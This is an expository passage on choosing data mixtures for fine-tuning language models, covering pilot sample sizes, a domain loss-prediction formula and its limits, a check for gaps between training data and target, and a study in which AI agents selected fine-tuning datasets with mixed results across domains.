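A developer can't fit a learning curve for a domain with no data, because there are no measurements to fit it to and the formula gives an infinite loss at n = 0. The developer first has to collect a pilot sample large enough to train on subsets of several sizes and still leave some examples for testing.

How many examples are needed depends on the model and the task. Tae and Whang say that a few dozen are usually enough to get past the stage where a model is roughly guessing. With 30 examples per slice, their curves were noisy, but the method still reached a loss of 0.475, compared with 0.508 for an equal split. However, each slice also had 500 examples for measuring the loss, so a developer with only 30 examples of a domain couldn't have drawn those curves.

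Fine-tuning a language model may need more data. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) compares ways of dividing human labelling between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its curves could be noisy below 5,000 labelled examples, and the ranking of the options kept changing. The 5,000 figure is a total budget, not a minimum for each domain, but the result suggests caution about small pilots.

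A pilot also has to resemble the requests that the system will receive, which translated text often doesn't.

A newer method takes account of what a model learns from other domains. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, predict the loss on a domain as

loss = C × (N + k × M^α)^(−β) + E

N is the number of tokens from the domain, and M is the number from all other domains. The term k × M^α converts the other data into an equivalent amount of domain data, and E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. The formula gives a finite loss even when N is zero.

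The researchers started with 660,000 tokens each of instruction following, mathematics and code. They then varied one domain at a time, from a third of that amount to three times as much, and fitted the formula to the results. In controlled tests, the formula's recommended split gave losses averaging 0.66% above the best found by trying many splits. The best split also changed with budget size, so proportions that work in a small trial may not work in a large one.

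The formula has less support at zero. The smallest runs still had 220,000 tokens from the domain, so a prediction for none is an extrapolation. Li and colleagues also fitted five constants to five measurements for each domain, which leaves almost no way to tell whether the curve has the right shape. Because M stayed the same in all five runs, those runs can't show how the benefit from other domains grows with more data.

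### Improvements that fade and gains that cost something elsewhere

Changing the mix of data sometimes only helps a model learn faster, so the advantage disappears with more training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, show that a new mix can improve the best result a model could eventually reach only if the training data and the target already differ. When they gave seven types of text equal weight in both the training data and the target, five methods for choosing a better mix ended with average perplexities between 19.66 and 20.17, compared with 19.71 for an equal split.

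One proposed check needs one ordinary training run. In its simplest form, it subtracts the model's loss on the training data from its loss on the target, then subtracts the same difference for a reference model that never saw the training data. Suppose the model's losses are 2.6 on the target and 2.0 on the training data, and the reference model's are 2.5 and 2.1. The result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Subtracting the reference model's difference allows for the target being harder to predict in general.

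Wang and colleagues point out that a result near zero doesn't rule out a gap. If one domain makes up 2% of the target and its loss is higher by 1, it adds only 0.02 to the result. That is less than the 0.076 they measured in the experiment with no gap, so a developer would have to check a suspected domain separately. A large result doesn't guarantee that a new mix will close the gap, because the available data may lack the needed examples.

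Filling one gap can also make a model worse at something else. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents chose public datasets for fine-tuning small language models in mathematics, code, science, medicine and finance. The agents had five rounds and saw test results after each. The researchers then tested the models on questions the agents had never seen.

The most successful agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised one model's scores in medicine from 23.7% to 38.5% and in code from 26.7% to 39.3%, but the same model's score in mathematics fell from 38.9% to 34.6%. Across three models and five domains, the average gain was 2.3 points. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the model scored best on the agent's own tests before the last round, so collecting more data and training further had made it worse. A developer who tested only the domain with the gap would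 have missed both the drop in mathematics and the decline in later rounds.
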